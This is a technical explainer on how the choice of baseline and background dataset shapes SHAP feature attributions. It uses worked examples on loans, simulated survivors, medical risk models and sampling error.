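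Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tried to find suitable baseline values automatically for neural networks. They break the output down into patterns. A pattern is a set of features that adds an effect only when all of them are present, on top of the effects of any smaller sets. The Shapley formula divides each pattern's effect equally among its features. Ren and colleagues look for the baseline values that explain the model with the fewest patterns.

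For example, suppose the output is (a − 2) × (b − 3), with a = 3 and b = 4, which gives 1. With a baseline of (2, 3), the output is zero unless both features are present, so there is a single pattern and each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 1), there are four patterns: 2 for the empty set, −4 for a, −3 for b and 6 for the pair. The attributions are −1 for a and 0 for b. Ren and colleagues call these values incorrect, but they add up to the difference between the output of 1 and the baseline's output of 2, so the objection is to the choice of baseline.

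Checking every pattern takes too long for a model with many features. Unsuitable baselines tend to create extra patterns with few features, so the method adjusts the baseline step by step to reduce the effects of such patterns. Ren and colleagues tested it on 100 artificial functions in which the right baseline for each variable was either 0 or 1. The learned value was closer to the right one at least 98% of the time. On functions from an earlier study, the figure was between 87% and 92%. In another artificial dataset, all the attributions were correct, compared with 83% for a zero baseline and 73% for a mean baseline. But the "correct" answers in these tests follow from the same principle as the method, which is that the simplest set of patterns is the true one.

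On real data, the correct attributions were unknown. Ren and colleagues explained a network that uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One person had no capital gains, yet the substitute values from SAGE, a related attribution method, gave this feature a large positive attribution. Ren and colleagues considered this abnormal, because having no capital gains should not suggest a high income. That is a reasonable expectation about people, but the network may have learned a different pattern. If it had learned to associate small gains with lower pay, having none could raise its output. Different starting values mostly led to similar learned baselines, but Ren and colleagues list the large amount of computation required as the method's shortcoming.

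Under the lender's refusal rule, a baseline of A (20%, 0) produces one pattern in total over the four past records, B (20%, 1) and C (50%, 0) produce three each, and D (50%, 1) produces nine. The criterion therefore favors A, but any row with debt of at most 40% and less than one missed payment does equally well, including the row of zeros and the mean record. All of these baselines split the credit for the refusal equally between debt and the missed payment. An applicant who wants to know why someone with the same payment history got the loan still needs B as the baseline, even though it produces more patterns.

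## How does averaging over training records replace a single baseline?

SHAP usually compares the applicant with many real records, rather than one fixed row, and averages the results. These records are called the background dataset, or background.

To find the value of one coalition, the software goes through the background record by record:

1. Take the values of the present features from the applicant.
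2. Copy the values of all the other features from one background record.
3. Run the model on this composite record and note the output.
4. Do the same with every other background record.
5. Average the outputs.

For a background of n records, r₁ to rₙ, the coalition value is

v(S) = (1/n) × Σ f(x on the features in S, rₖ on all other features)

where the sum runs over the n records. The Shapley formula then works on these averages exactly as it did on single outputs. With six features and 100 background records, an exact calculation takes 64 × 100 = 6,400 runs of the model.

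### Which links between features survive

Each composite record gets all its substitute values from the same background record. If people with high debt also tend to have missed payments, the substitutes keep that pattern. But the software selects the substitutes without using the applicant's own values, so any link between present and absent features is lost. This approach, known as marginal filling, can produce implausible composite records.

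Quantitative Input Influence (QII), an older method, draws each absent feature separately. Merrick and Taly point out that this also removes the dependence among the absent features.

Drawing whole records from the background can give different attributions from drawing each feature's value separately. Suppose the lender's background held only records A (20% debt, no missed payments) and D (50% debt, one missed payment). The refusal rule outputs 0 for A and 1 for D, so the base value is 0.5 with whole records. Separate draws would also produce the combinations (20%, 1) and (50%, 0). The rule outputs 0 for both, so the base value would fall to 0.25. Debt and missed payments would each get an attribution of 0.25 with whole records and 0.375 with separate draws.

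### Averaging the attributions gives the same answer

The analyst can also compute a full set of attributions against each background record alone and then average the attributions to get exactly the same result.

To see why, write vₖ(S) for the coalition value against record k alone, and w(S) for the weight of coalition S in the Shapley formula. The weight depends on the number of features, not on the record. The attribution of feature i against the whole background is

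φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [average of vₖ(S ∪ {i}) − average of vₖ(S)]

The order of summing and averaging makes no difference, so this equals

φᵢ = average over k of { Σ w(S) × [vₖ(S ∪ {i}) − vₖ(S)] }

The expression in braces is the attribution of feature i against record k alone.

This property, called linearity, includes the last of Shapley's four conditions, which concerns summed games. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) compares it to an employee who works for two companies. The employee's total pay should be the sum of the two salaries, and performance at one company should not affect pay at the other. In SHAP, each background record is like a separate company.

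Merrick and Taly proved the result in 2019, as did Chen, Lundberg and Lee in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. The same year, Sundararajan and Najmi defined one of their versions of the Shapley value as the expected attribution against a randomly drawn baseline. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives the same average for the version of SHAP that finds attributions by fitting a regression.

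The proof requires every coalition to use the same background records with the same weights. It therefore does not cover methods that give more weight to records resembling the applicant on the coalition's features, because those weights change from one coalition to the next.

Linearity also saves computing time. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) use it to explain models made of decision trees in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*. A background record affects the result for one leaf of a tree only through which tests it passes on the path to that leaf. Six yes/no tests allow at most 64 combinations of results, so their algorithm counts the background records with each combination instead of processing them one at a time. It explained about 3 million predictions against about 5 million background records in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier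 method.

### The refused applicant against all four records

For the applicant (50%, 1), the refusal rule gives these outputs on composites with the lender's records A (20%, 0), B (20%, 1), C (50%, 0) and D (50%, 1):

| Present features | With A | With B | With C | With D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Debt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
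| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column holds the coalition values. The Shapley formula turns them into attributions:

- Debt: ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.375
- Missed payments: ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.375

Applying the formula to each of the other columns gives the attributions against one record at a time:

| Background record | Output for that record | Debt | Missed payments | Sum of attributions |
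|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20%, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B (20%, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (50%, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D (50%, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Both methods give 0.375 for each feature. These attributions sum to 0.75, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the base value of 0.25. Record D contributes nothing to either attribution because it matches the applicant.

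### What the average improves

With averaging, no single record determines the explanation. If a feature's value matches one background record, only that record's contribution to the feature's attribution is lost. In the killer whale example, a background containing both the black and the white image gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5.

A feature that the model does not use still receives an attribution of zero. Its attribution is zero against every record, so the average is also zero, as Merrick and Taly note.

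The base value also becomes easier to interpret. Here it is a refusal rate of one in four. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the average output as a more intuitive starting point than the output for a chosen input, which can be arbitrary. The analyst must still choose the background, but can describe it as a group of people, such as last year's applicants.

### Why the average input is not a shortcut

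It would be quicker to average the background records first and use the result as a single baseline. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, originally did this.

The idea of averaging over training records came from two simplifications in Lundberg and Lee's paper. They defined a coalition's value as the model's expected output given the present features, which is hard to calculate. If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, so filling in the absent features from background records and averaging the outputs gives the expected output. If the model is also linear, running it once with the absent features set to their averages gives the same result. Lundberg and Lee built DeepSHAP on DeepLIFT and interpreted DeepLIFT's single reference as the average input.

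Neural networks are generally not linear, so the second simplification fails. Under the refusal rule, each feature gets 0.5 against the mean of the four records, instead of the 0.375 from averaging the attributions. The relative shares can change as well. With only A and B in the background, averaging the attributions gives 0.75 for debt and 0.25 for missed payments, but using the mean of A and B as the baseline gives 0.5 for each.

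Chen and colleagues corrected this in their 2019 paper by running the method against each background record and averaging the attributions. In their later paper with the CIFAR-10 experiment, they say the original description of DeepSHAP was so brief that it is hard to know exactly what the method involved. The current version in the SHAP library uses many background records, and its attributions sum to the prediction minus the model's average output over those records.

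### Very different comparisons can have the same average

A different background could also have given the applicant 0.375 for each feature. If it contained three people like A and one like D, each feature's attribution would be 0.5 in three comparisons and 0 in the fourth, which again averages 0.375. The base value would still be 0.25.

But the two averages come from different comparisons. In the second background, everyone who got a loan had both lower debt and a cleaner history than the applicant. In the first, one person with the same missed payment got a loan, and so did another with the same debt. An applicant might want to know about those two people, but the average doesn't show them.

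Positive and negative attributions can also cancel when averaged. Merrick and Taly explained a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it is a working day. For 9 p.m. on a day in May, the model predicted 210 rentals, compared with an average of 151. The average attribution was 47 for temperature and only 3 for the hour, even though the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60% of the single-record comparisons.

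They then used k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups with similar values, to divide the comparisons into five groups:

| Share of background records | Average prediction for the group | Attribution of the hour | Attribution of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |

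The hour raises the prediction by 140 compared with the quietest group and lowers it by 247 compared with the busiest. The quietest group is probably mostly night hours, and the busiest mostly rush hours. An evening hour lies between them, so the attributions nearly cancel, even though the model relies heavily on the time of day.

An average can also dilute a large effect that appears in few comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained why another model gave a well-educated person only a small chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains had an average attribution of −0.03. Almost all of this came from a group of 4.4% of the background records, against which the attribution was −0.70. The model gave the people in that group an average probability of 0.99, mainly because of their high capital gains. The well-educated person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in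 the data, so the feature had no effect in most of the other comparisons.

Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the single-record attributions before relying on their average. An analyst can plot the attributions, report their variance or interquartile range (the range of the middle half), or show the average for each cluster. Merrick and Taly used five clusters, a number they chose arbitrarily. Using more clusters describes the comparisons more precisely but makes the explanation longer.

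Adding more background records reduces the sampling error in the average, but the spread remains because the hour's effect differs between midnight and rush hour.

### A comparison with a population

Averaging over real records does not make a feature absent, because the model still receives a debt figure and a number of missed payments every time it runs. The coalition value of 0.5 for debt means that the model would refuse half of the people in the background if they had the applicant's debt and kept their own payment histories. It does not mean that the model would give a 0.5 probability of refusal if the applicant's debt were its only input.

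The attributions are therefore contrastive, explaining why the model gave this output rather than that of some comparison group. Laberge and Pequignot give an example with a single comparison record, in which the attributions explain why a model assigns one person a higher risk of stroke than another. With a background dataset, SHAP makes this comparison with every person in it and averages the resulting attributions.

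*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the background dataset is part of the definition of the attributions, not only a means of estimating them. Two analysts who use different background datasets can therefore get different attributions even if both calculate them perfectly.

Merrick and Taly's example of a moving company shows how much the population matters. A model recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting, and it recommends an applicant who is both. Each condition is equally necessary. In the background, 10% are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are. The attributions for being male and for lifting are:

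- 0.5 and 0.5 against the women
- 0 and 1 against the men who are not good lifters
- 0 and 0 against the men who are

The weighted averages are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Being male gets little credit because it distinguishes the applicant from only a tenth of the background. An auditor who saw only the 0.05 might conclude that sex hardly affects the model's recommendations, although the model never recommends a woman.

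## Whom should the background records represent?

The moving company's auditor could get a more useful answer by using only the women as the background. The attribution for being male would then be 0.5 instead of 0.05. Both numbers are correct, but the 0.05 helps explain why the model recommends this man rather than a typical person in the records, while the 0.5 helps explain why it recommends him rather than one of the women.

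Merrick and Taly argue that the background is part of the question an explanation answers, and that the person who wants the explanation should choose it deliberately. They recommend starting with a contrastive question. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, the student probably wants to know what kept it from an A−. The background should then contain only submissions that got an A−. For a refused loan, they compare the applicant with approved applicants.

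They also show what can happen when the background records have little to do with the question. To explain the low prediction for the well-educated person without capital gains, they tried a background of imaginary people, drawing each value evenly from the feature's whole range. Nearly all of these people had capital gains. The base value rose from 0.24 to 0.82, and the attribution of capital gains went from −0.03 to −0.79. This correctly explains why the person scores lower than people with large capital gains, but hardly anyone would ask for that comparison.

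### The psychology of why-questions

Merrick and Taly take their argument from psychology, including Kahneman and Miller's *Norm Theory* (1986). *Norm Theory* proposes that people judge an event by comparing it with alternatives that come to mind afterwards. These alternatives form a norm, and asking why the event happened implies that it departed from that norm. For example, "Why was John angry?" suggests that John would normally be calm. A good answer therefore has to explain why what happened differed from what would have been more normal.

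People can disagree about a cause because they have different norms in mind. Kahneman and Miller borrow an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. The wife is comparing today with other days, when her husband had the same ulcer but felt fine, while the doctor is comparing him with other people.

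SHAP would reproduce either answer, depending on the background. Suppose a model predicts indigestion only for someone who has an ulcer and eats parsnips. If the background contains the same person on days when he ate something else, the parsnips get an attribution of 1 and the ulcer gets 0. If it contains people without ulcers who also ate parsnips, the ulcer gets 1 and the parsnips get 0.

Kahneman and Miller add that something people take for granted cannot serve as a cause. Nobody explains an ordinary fire by the presence of oxygen, even though the fire needed it. SHAP would likewise assign oxygen a value of zero if every background record included it.

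In an experiment by Miller, student nurses and graduate nurses explained why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned attractions of the profession, and the graduates more often mentioned their own qualities, such as liking people. The difference disappeared when the question specified a comparison, either with other professions or with friends who had not become nurses, so the two groups had apparently interpreted the original question differently. Two analysts who explain the same prediction with different backgrounds may likewise be answering different questions.

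This research supports the claim that people ask contrastive questions, but it does not show that SHAP answers them well. Kahneman and Miller suggest that a person may think of only about half a dozen alternatives at once, whereas SHAP may average across a thousand records. Merrick and Taly support their approach with case studies of three models. These show that the attributions change with the question, but they do not show that people understand the attributions better.

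### One survivor and four comparison groups

*Explaining a simple OR function*, an example in SHAP's documentation, shows how much the choice of background can change an explanation. It uses 40,000 simulated passengers, loosely inspired by the Titanic, who are randomly assigned to be young or adult and male or female. Everyone who is young or female survives, and every adult man dies. The example trains a model that reproduces this rule almost exactly, then uses SHAP to explain why the model predicts survival for a young boy.

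| Background | Base value | Attribution of being young | Attribution of not being female |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training set | 0.76 | 0.385 | −0.145 |
| Only those who died | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only survivors | 1 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Only young women | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model's output is 1 for the boy in every row, so the attributions add up to 1 minus the base value. To see where they come from, we can compare the boy with one passenger of each kind:

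| Compared with | Output for that passenger | Being young | Not being female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another boy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A young woman | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An adult woman | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| An adult man | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the adult woman needs a calculation. If we change her sex first, she becomes an adult man and the output falls from 1 to 0. Making him young then raises it back to 1. If we change her age first, neither change affects the output. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for being young and −0.5 for not being female.

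The training set contains about equal numbers of the four kinds of passenger, so a boy's average attributions are 0.375 for being young and −0.125 for not being female. The documentation's figures differ slightly because of sampling error. The second attribution is negative, even though young passengers survive regardless of sex, because SHAP also counts the effect a feature has when the other features are unknown, as the documentation explains. The negative value comes entirely from the comparisons with adult women, who survive only because of their sex.

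The explanation is simplest when the background contains only passengers who died. They were all adult men, so the boy differs from them only in being young, and SHAP attributes the entire difference in prediction to his age. According to the documentation, the question changes from how the boy differs from a typical passenger to how he differs from those who died.

With only survivors in the background, the attributions add up to zero because there is no difference in output to explain. The individual attributions are not zero, because about a third of the survivors are adult women. If the share were exactly a third, the attributions would be 1/6 and −1/6, close to the documentation's 0.14 and −0.14.

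Young women are young and survived, just like the boy, so neither his age nor his sex gets any credit when they are the background, even though being young saved him. The same background works well for an adult man, who gets −0.5 for each feature because he would have survived if he had been either young or female.

According to the documentation, explanations are often clearer when the background group is well defined. However, the survivors are as well defined a group as those who died, and using them as the background produces the more puzzling explanation. The group's output also needs to differ from the explained record's, because otherwise there is no difference to explain.

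### A 74-year-old man and other older men

In the paper with the CIFAR-10 experiment, Chen and colleagues compared two backgrounds for a medical model. They trained a neural network on data from NHANES I, a US health survey from the 1970s, to predict whether a person would die within 15 years. The model's AUC was 0.872, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

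Chen and colleagues then explained the prediction for a 74-year-old man. With 1,000 random people from the training data as the background, his age and sex received much of the credit, because many of those people were younger or female. When the background was 1,000 men over 60, sex received none, age received less, and physical activity received much more.

They suggest that physical activity may matter more here because it prolongs active life, particularly for older people. But an attribution describes the model, and the background could have changed the attribution in at least two ways. The man's activity level may have differed more from the average for older men than from the average for everyone. Or the model may respond more strongly to activity at older ages, which a background of older men would show more clearly. A single example is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

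Chen and colleagues argue that an epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare a 74-year-old man with the general population. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know what the patient could change. But an insurer might want to know how much of his predicted risk comes from his age, and the second background moves most of that contribution into the base value. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), an earlier version of the work, found that age was the most important feature across all 8,023 training records when the background was a random sample.

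To avoid choosing each group by hand, Chen and colleagues propose clustering the training records by features that people cannot change but readers find meaningful, such as age and sex. The background for each person is the cluster whose center is closest to that person. They used k-means to form eight clusters, one of which contained 1,137 men aged 62 to 75.

The choice of clustering features affects the explanation because a feature that varies little within the background usually gets small attributions. If the analyst also grouped people by blood pressure, the explanation would show less of blood pressure's effect. Kahneman and Miller describe a similar pattern in everyday thinking. When people imagine how an accident could have turned out differently, they hold some features of the event constant and vary others.

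Chen and colleagues checked the results by replacing the features with the highest attributions and measuring how the predictions changed. The attributions based on older men did much better than those based on the general population, but the replacement values were averages for the same group of older men, which favored that background. The test is a fair check of whether the attributions explain predictions relative to older men, but it does not show that older men are the better background.

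*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) reports a similar effect in data on 442 people with diabetes. Watson explained the predictions for the 10% of patients with the worst outlook, using men in the oldest quarter of the data as the background. The attributions for age and sex moved toward zero, while body mass index and blood pressure, which patients can partly control, had large attributions on average.

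### Backgrounds in which half the patients die

An analyst also chooses a population when deciding how many background records should have each outcome. In medical data, the outcome of interest is often rare, so a randomly sampled background contains few cases of it. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) recommend equal numbers of records with and without the outcome.

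They tested this on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. It covers 44,918 patients, of whom 8.8% died in the hospital. They trained a neural network to predict death from 21 measurements, such as age, oxygen saturation and blood urea nitrogen. Its AUC was 0.827. They then explained the same network with two backgrounds of equal size, one in which 8.8% of the patients had died and one in which 50% had.

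Liu and colleagues first examined beeswarm plots, which show one dot per patient for each feature, colored by the feature's value and positioned by its attribution. With the unbalanced background, they marked 14 dots that did not fit the general trend, including one that went against the tendency of old age to raise predicted risk. After they balanced the background, 11 of the 14 fitted the trend.

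Liu and colleagues then balanced the patients being explained as well, by leaving out most of those who survived. This reduced the number of patients from 8,982 to 1,579 and the running time from 17 minutes to under 4. Two more unusual dots disappeared, and they describe these as corrected. But SHAP calculates each patient's attributions separately, so removing some patients cannot correct the attributions of others. Either these two patients were among those left out, or their dots looked less unusual with fewer dots around them.

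The last dot belonged to a patient with one of the highest chloride levels in the data. When Liu and colleagues replaced this level with the most similar patient's, the attribution changed from positive to negative, in line with those of other patients with high chloride. They concluded that the patient was a genuine outlier.

They also tested whether balancing improved the feature ranking. For each ranking, they trained new networks on only the top few features and compared their AUCs.

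| Features used | Unbalanced background and patients | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| Top 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Top 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Top 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

The gain is small and limited mainly to models with very few features. With 12 or more features, the AUCs from the two rankings never differ by more than 0.001. A background with 40% deaths gave an AUC of only 0.736 for the top three features, so most of the gain appeared between 40% and 50% deaths. Liu and colleagues explained only one trained network, and another might have given a different ranking.

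### Does balancing make the attributions more accurate?

A background with few deaths has a low base value, so the attributions for patients who died add up to a larger total. Liu and colleagues argue that SHAP probably overestimates these attributions, but the larger total is correct for a comparison with that background.

The effect of balancing follows from the rule that attributions against a background are the average of those against its individual records. If p is the share of background patients who died, then

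φ = p × φ(died) + (1 − p) × φ(survived)

Here φ(died) is a feature's average attribution against the patients who died, and φ(survived) is its average against those who survived. Raising p from 0.088 to 0.5 gives much more weight to the comparisons with patients who died, but does not make either set of comparisons more accurate.

In the survival example, the boy's youth gets an attribution of 1 against the passengers who died and 1/6 against the survivors. A quarter of the passengers died, so averaging over the real mix gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.375. A 50:50 background gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.583, which compares the boy with a hypothetical ship on which half the passengers died.

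A 50:50 background of hospital patients likewise represents a population that does not exist, so describing its base value as the average predicted risk for patients at the hospital would be misleading. A background of survivors alone shows more directly why the model gives a patient a higher risk than it gives survivors. An analyst interested in both comparisons can report them separately.

An analyst may still have a practical reason to include more patients who died. nliulab's *BalanceSHAP*, the software that accompanies the study, uses 1,000 background records in its demonstration. At the study's death rate, a random sample of that size would include only about 88 patients who died. The analyst could instead draw 500 patients who died and 500 who survived, then weight the two groups' results by 8.8% and 91.2%, which would keep the real population as the comparison.

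A smoother beeswarm plot doesn't show that the attributions are accurate either. A patient can depart from the general trend because the model combines features in an unusual way for that patient, and a doctor may need to know this. Liu and colleagues recognize that some unusual dots are genuine, but they have no correct attributions to compare them with, so they can't tell which dots are not.

Their ranking test is more convincing if the goal is only to choose features for a smaller model. The analyst can judge a background by how well the resulting model predicts, whether or not the background represents a real population. *Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection* (Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses different backgrounds for different goals. For example, to find features that contribute to bias against women, it explains the predictions for women with men as the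 background.

They also give an example with two features, which shows that a background can hide a difference in importance but not, as they claim, that it can reverse the ranking. With a background from one class, the importance scores are 4.6 and 0.8. With all the data as the background, the scores are 0 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the features are effectively tied.

### Later studies of class balance

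Rai, He and colleagues (2025) studied a much rarer outcome, lung cancer, in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*. Their data came from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which holds anonymized records from general practices in the UK. It included 8,412 people with lung cancer and about 1.39 million without, so 0.6% had the disease.

The researchers drew eight training sets of 13,460 people each. The share with lung cancer ranged from 50% down to the original 0.6%, or 82 cases. They trained three types of model on each set, explained the predictions for the same 100 patients, and compared each model's ten most important features with those of the model trained on balanced data.

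The lists became less similar as lung cancer became rarer in the training data. One measure was rank agreement, the number of features in the same position on both lists divided by the number of different features across both lists. For models trained on the original mix, it was below 10% for all three types. This measure is strict, because moving the top feature to the bottom changes every feature's position and reduces the agreement to zero, even if the rest keep their order.

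These results do not isolate the effect of the background, because Rai and colleagues trained a new model for every mix. For one patient with lung cancer, the attribution of smoking was 0.16 in the balanced model and 0.05 in the model trained on the original mix, which also predicted a lower risk. With only 82 cases to learn from, that model's predictions rose and fell erratically with age, while the balanced model's rose steadily. Much of the change in the explanations may therefore reflect real differences between the models.

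Rai and colleagues treat the balanced model as the standard for comparison, partly because researchers often balance their data before training. They acknowledge that balancing misrepresents how common lung cancer is and inflates the predicted probabilities. Low agreement with the balanced model therefore does not prove that the other explanations are wrong.

*Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance and Stability* (Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty. The researchers used 7,601 records from Finnish patients with type 2 diabetes and balanced them with SMOTE, which creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones from the rarer group. Attributions tended to be larger with balanced data, but the researchers used the same records for training and as the background, so balancing changed both the model and the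 background. Of these three studies, only the one by Liu and colleagues kept the model fixed while changing the background.

### Does the freedom to choose make explanations arbitrary?

Different backgrounds can give different explanations of the same prediction. Watson argues that explanations depend on their purpose but are not arbitrary. In his view, not every prediction has one best explanation, but some explanations are better than others. Once someone has said which outcome they want to compare with and which features should stay similar, most of the possible backgrounds no longer fit the question.

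Watson gives an example based on COMPAS, a system that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its makers have not published the model, so he trained a substitute on records from Broward County, Florida. He wanted to know why it gave some defendants very high scores when similar people got low ones. As the background, he chose 356 people aged 33 or younger who had at least one earlier offense but a predicted risk in the lower half. With this background, the attribution to race differed significantly more between Black and white defendants than it did with the whole dataset as the background.

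Still, a question stated in words rarely determines exactly which records to use. Chen and colleagues used men over 60 to explain the 74-year-old's prediction, but they used a cluster of men aged 62 to 75 when they analyzed the larger group. Both are reasonable interpretations of "older men". An analyst can test how much the exact limits matter by changing them slightly and repeating the calculation.

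A more serious problem arises if the person's interests influence the choice. Watson proposes selecting the background whose attributions lead to the highest expected reward for the person asking. In his example, a defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 if the model is biased and −1 if it is not. If the defendant believes that the probability of bias is p, the expected reward for suing is

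5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

This is 2.6 if p is 0.6 and 3.8 if p is 0.8. The rule therefore favors whichever background makes the model look most biased. The company could apply the same rule with its own rewards and choose the background that makes the model look fair. Even if each side stated its question openly, its choice of background would depend on the answer it wanted. Choosing the background before calculating any attributions would prevent this.

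The person affected by a decision may not get to choose the question, since a hospital or lender usually runs the software. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a manipulated or heavily skewed background can greatly distort explanations. It treats the choice of reference data as unimportant as long as their distribution is close to that of the training data. That standard would catch some manipulation, but it would also count against a background deliberately limited to older men. To tell a legitimate comparison from a rigged one, an outsider needs to know both the question and how the analyst selected the records.

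A clear question may also have no matching records in the background. The moving company's auditor might ask why the model recommends this man rather than a woman who is equally good at lifting, when the background contains no such woman. The auditor can create a reference record for her, since the model can score any combination of the two features. The model does not recommend her, so being male gets an attribution of 1.

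## How many background records are enough, and how should they be drawn?

After an analyst decides whom the background should represent, thousands of records may be suitable. Running time usually grows in proportion to the number of records used, so most analysts draw a random sample. A different sample would give different attributions. How much they differ depends on the sample size and on how much the attributions vary from one background record to the next.

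### The error from drawing a sample

An attribution against a background is the average of the attributions against its individual records. With K randomly drawn records it is a mean of K random values, so the usual formula for the error of a mean applies:

standard error = s / √K

Here s is the standard deviation of the single-record attributions across the whole comparison group. The standard error is the typical distance between the attribution computed from the sample and the one computed from the whole group.

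Suppose the lender has a large archive in which records like A, B, C and D are equally common. The refused applicant's debt has an attribution of 0.5 against A, 1 against B, and 0 against C and D. The mean is 0.375, and the standard deviation is

s = √[(0.5² + 1² + 0² + 0²) / 4 − 0.375²] = 0.41

The table shows how the error falls as the background grows, the chance of missing a rare category, and how much computation an exact calculation takes for a model with ten features.

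| Background records | Standard error for debt | Chance that a category held by 1% of people is absent | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.083 | 78% | 25,600 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 37% | 102,400 |
| 400 | 0.021 | 2% | 409,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | Less than 0.01% | 1,024,000 |

About 95% of samples give an attribution within two standard errors of the true value. For debt, that range is 0.29 to 0.46 with 100 records and 0.35 to 0.40 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many records. The formula applies when the sample is a small part of the group. The error is smaller if the sample includes most of the group, and zero if the analyst uses every record.

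A small error can still change the order of the features. Suppose records like B make up 27.5% of the archive, records like C make up 22.5%, and the other two kinds make up 25% each. The attributions are then 0.40 for debt and 0.35 for missed payments. Debt gets all the credit against B, missed payments get all of it against C, and the two features tie against A and D. Missed payments therefore rank first whenever the sample contains more records like C than like B, which happens in about 22% of samples of 100 records and about 1% of samples of 1,000. If B and C were equally common, the true attributions would be equal and the order would be random at any sample size.

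An analyst who has the single-record attributions can estimate s from one background. ModelOriented's kernelshap package reports standard errors, but these measure the error from sampling coalitions with the background held fixed, so they can be close to zero even if another background would give quite different attributions.

### Rare categories and stratified sampling

If 1% of people belong to a category, the chance that 100 random records include none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

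Suppose 1% of past borrowers have been bankrupt and the lender's model penalizes bankruptcy. An applicant who has never been bankrupt should get a little credit for that. If we draw 100 background records at random, 37% of such samples contain no bankrupt borrowers, so every record matches the applicant on this feature and its attribution is exactly zero. Another 37% contain one bankrupt borrower, which is the correct share. The remaining 26% contain two or more, so the attribution is about twice the correct size or larger.

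The same problem affects Merrick and Taly's income model, in which 4.4% of the background records produced almost all of the average capital gains attribution of −0.03. A random sample of 100 would typically include between two and six of these records, so the average could range from −0.014 to −0.042.

Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number of records from each group in advance. The analyst divides the archive into groups, draws some records from each, and weights each group's average attribution by its share of the archive:

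φ = Σ (share of group g) × (average attribution against the records drawn from group g)

For a background of 100 records, the analyst could draw ten bankrupt borrowers and ninety others. Each bankrupt borrower then gets a weight of 0.01/10 = 0.001, and each of the others gets 0.99/90 = 0.011. Without the weights, bankrupt borrowers would count for 10% of the background instead of 1%. The kernelshap package accepts a weight for each background row, so it can apply these weights directly.

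Stratifying can also reduce the error for common features, provided that the groups differ in their attributions. Suppose the lender draws 50 records with low debt and 50 with high debt from the archive in which all four kinds are equally common. The standard error for the applicant's debt falls from 0.041 to 0.018. Random sampling would need about 550 records to reach the same error. The gain is large because debt's attribution is zero for every high-debt record, so only the low-debt records contribute error. Stratifying by payment history instead would reduce the error only to 0.040. The most useful grouping therefore depends on which feature's attribution the analyst wants to measure precisely.

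### Library defaults and the base value of 0.76

SHAP's documentation calls 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 background records reasonable choices for the component that fills in absent features in tables. For models made of decision trees, it recommends 100 to 1,000 random records. The number of records greatly affects precision. In the loan example, the standard error would be 0.41 with one record and 0.013 with 1,000.

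The component for tables also uses at most 100 records by default. If an analyst supplies more, the library draws a subsample of 100 unless the analyst raises the `max_samples` setting. Someone who follows the advice for tree models and supplies 1,000 records may therefore get an explanation based on only 100.

This seems to have happened in SHAP's own survival example. The code passes 40,000 simulated passengers to the explainer for tree models. About a quarter of them are adult men, the only passengers who die, so the base value should be about 0.75. The documentation shows 0.7600, although the standard error with 40,000 records would be only 0.002.

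The base value and both attributions match a background of exactly 100 passengers that includes 24 adult men and 29 adult women:

- Base value: 1 − 0.24 = 0.76
- Not being female: −0.5 × 0.29 = −0.145
- Being young: 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.385

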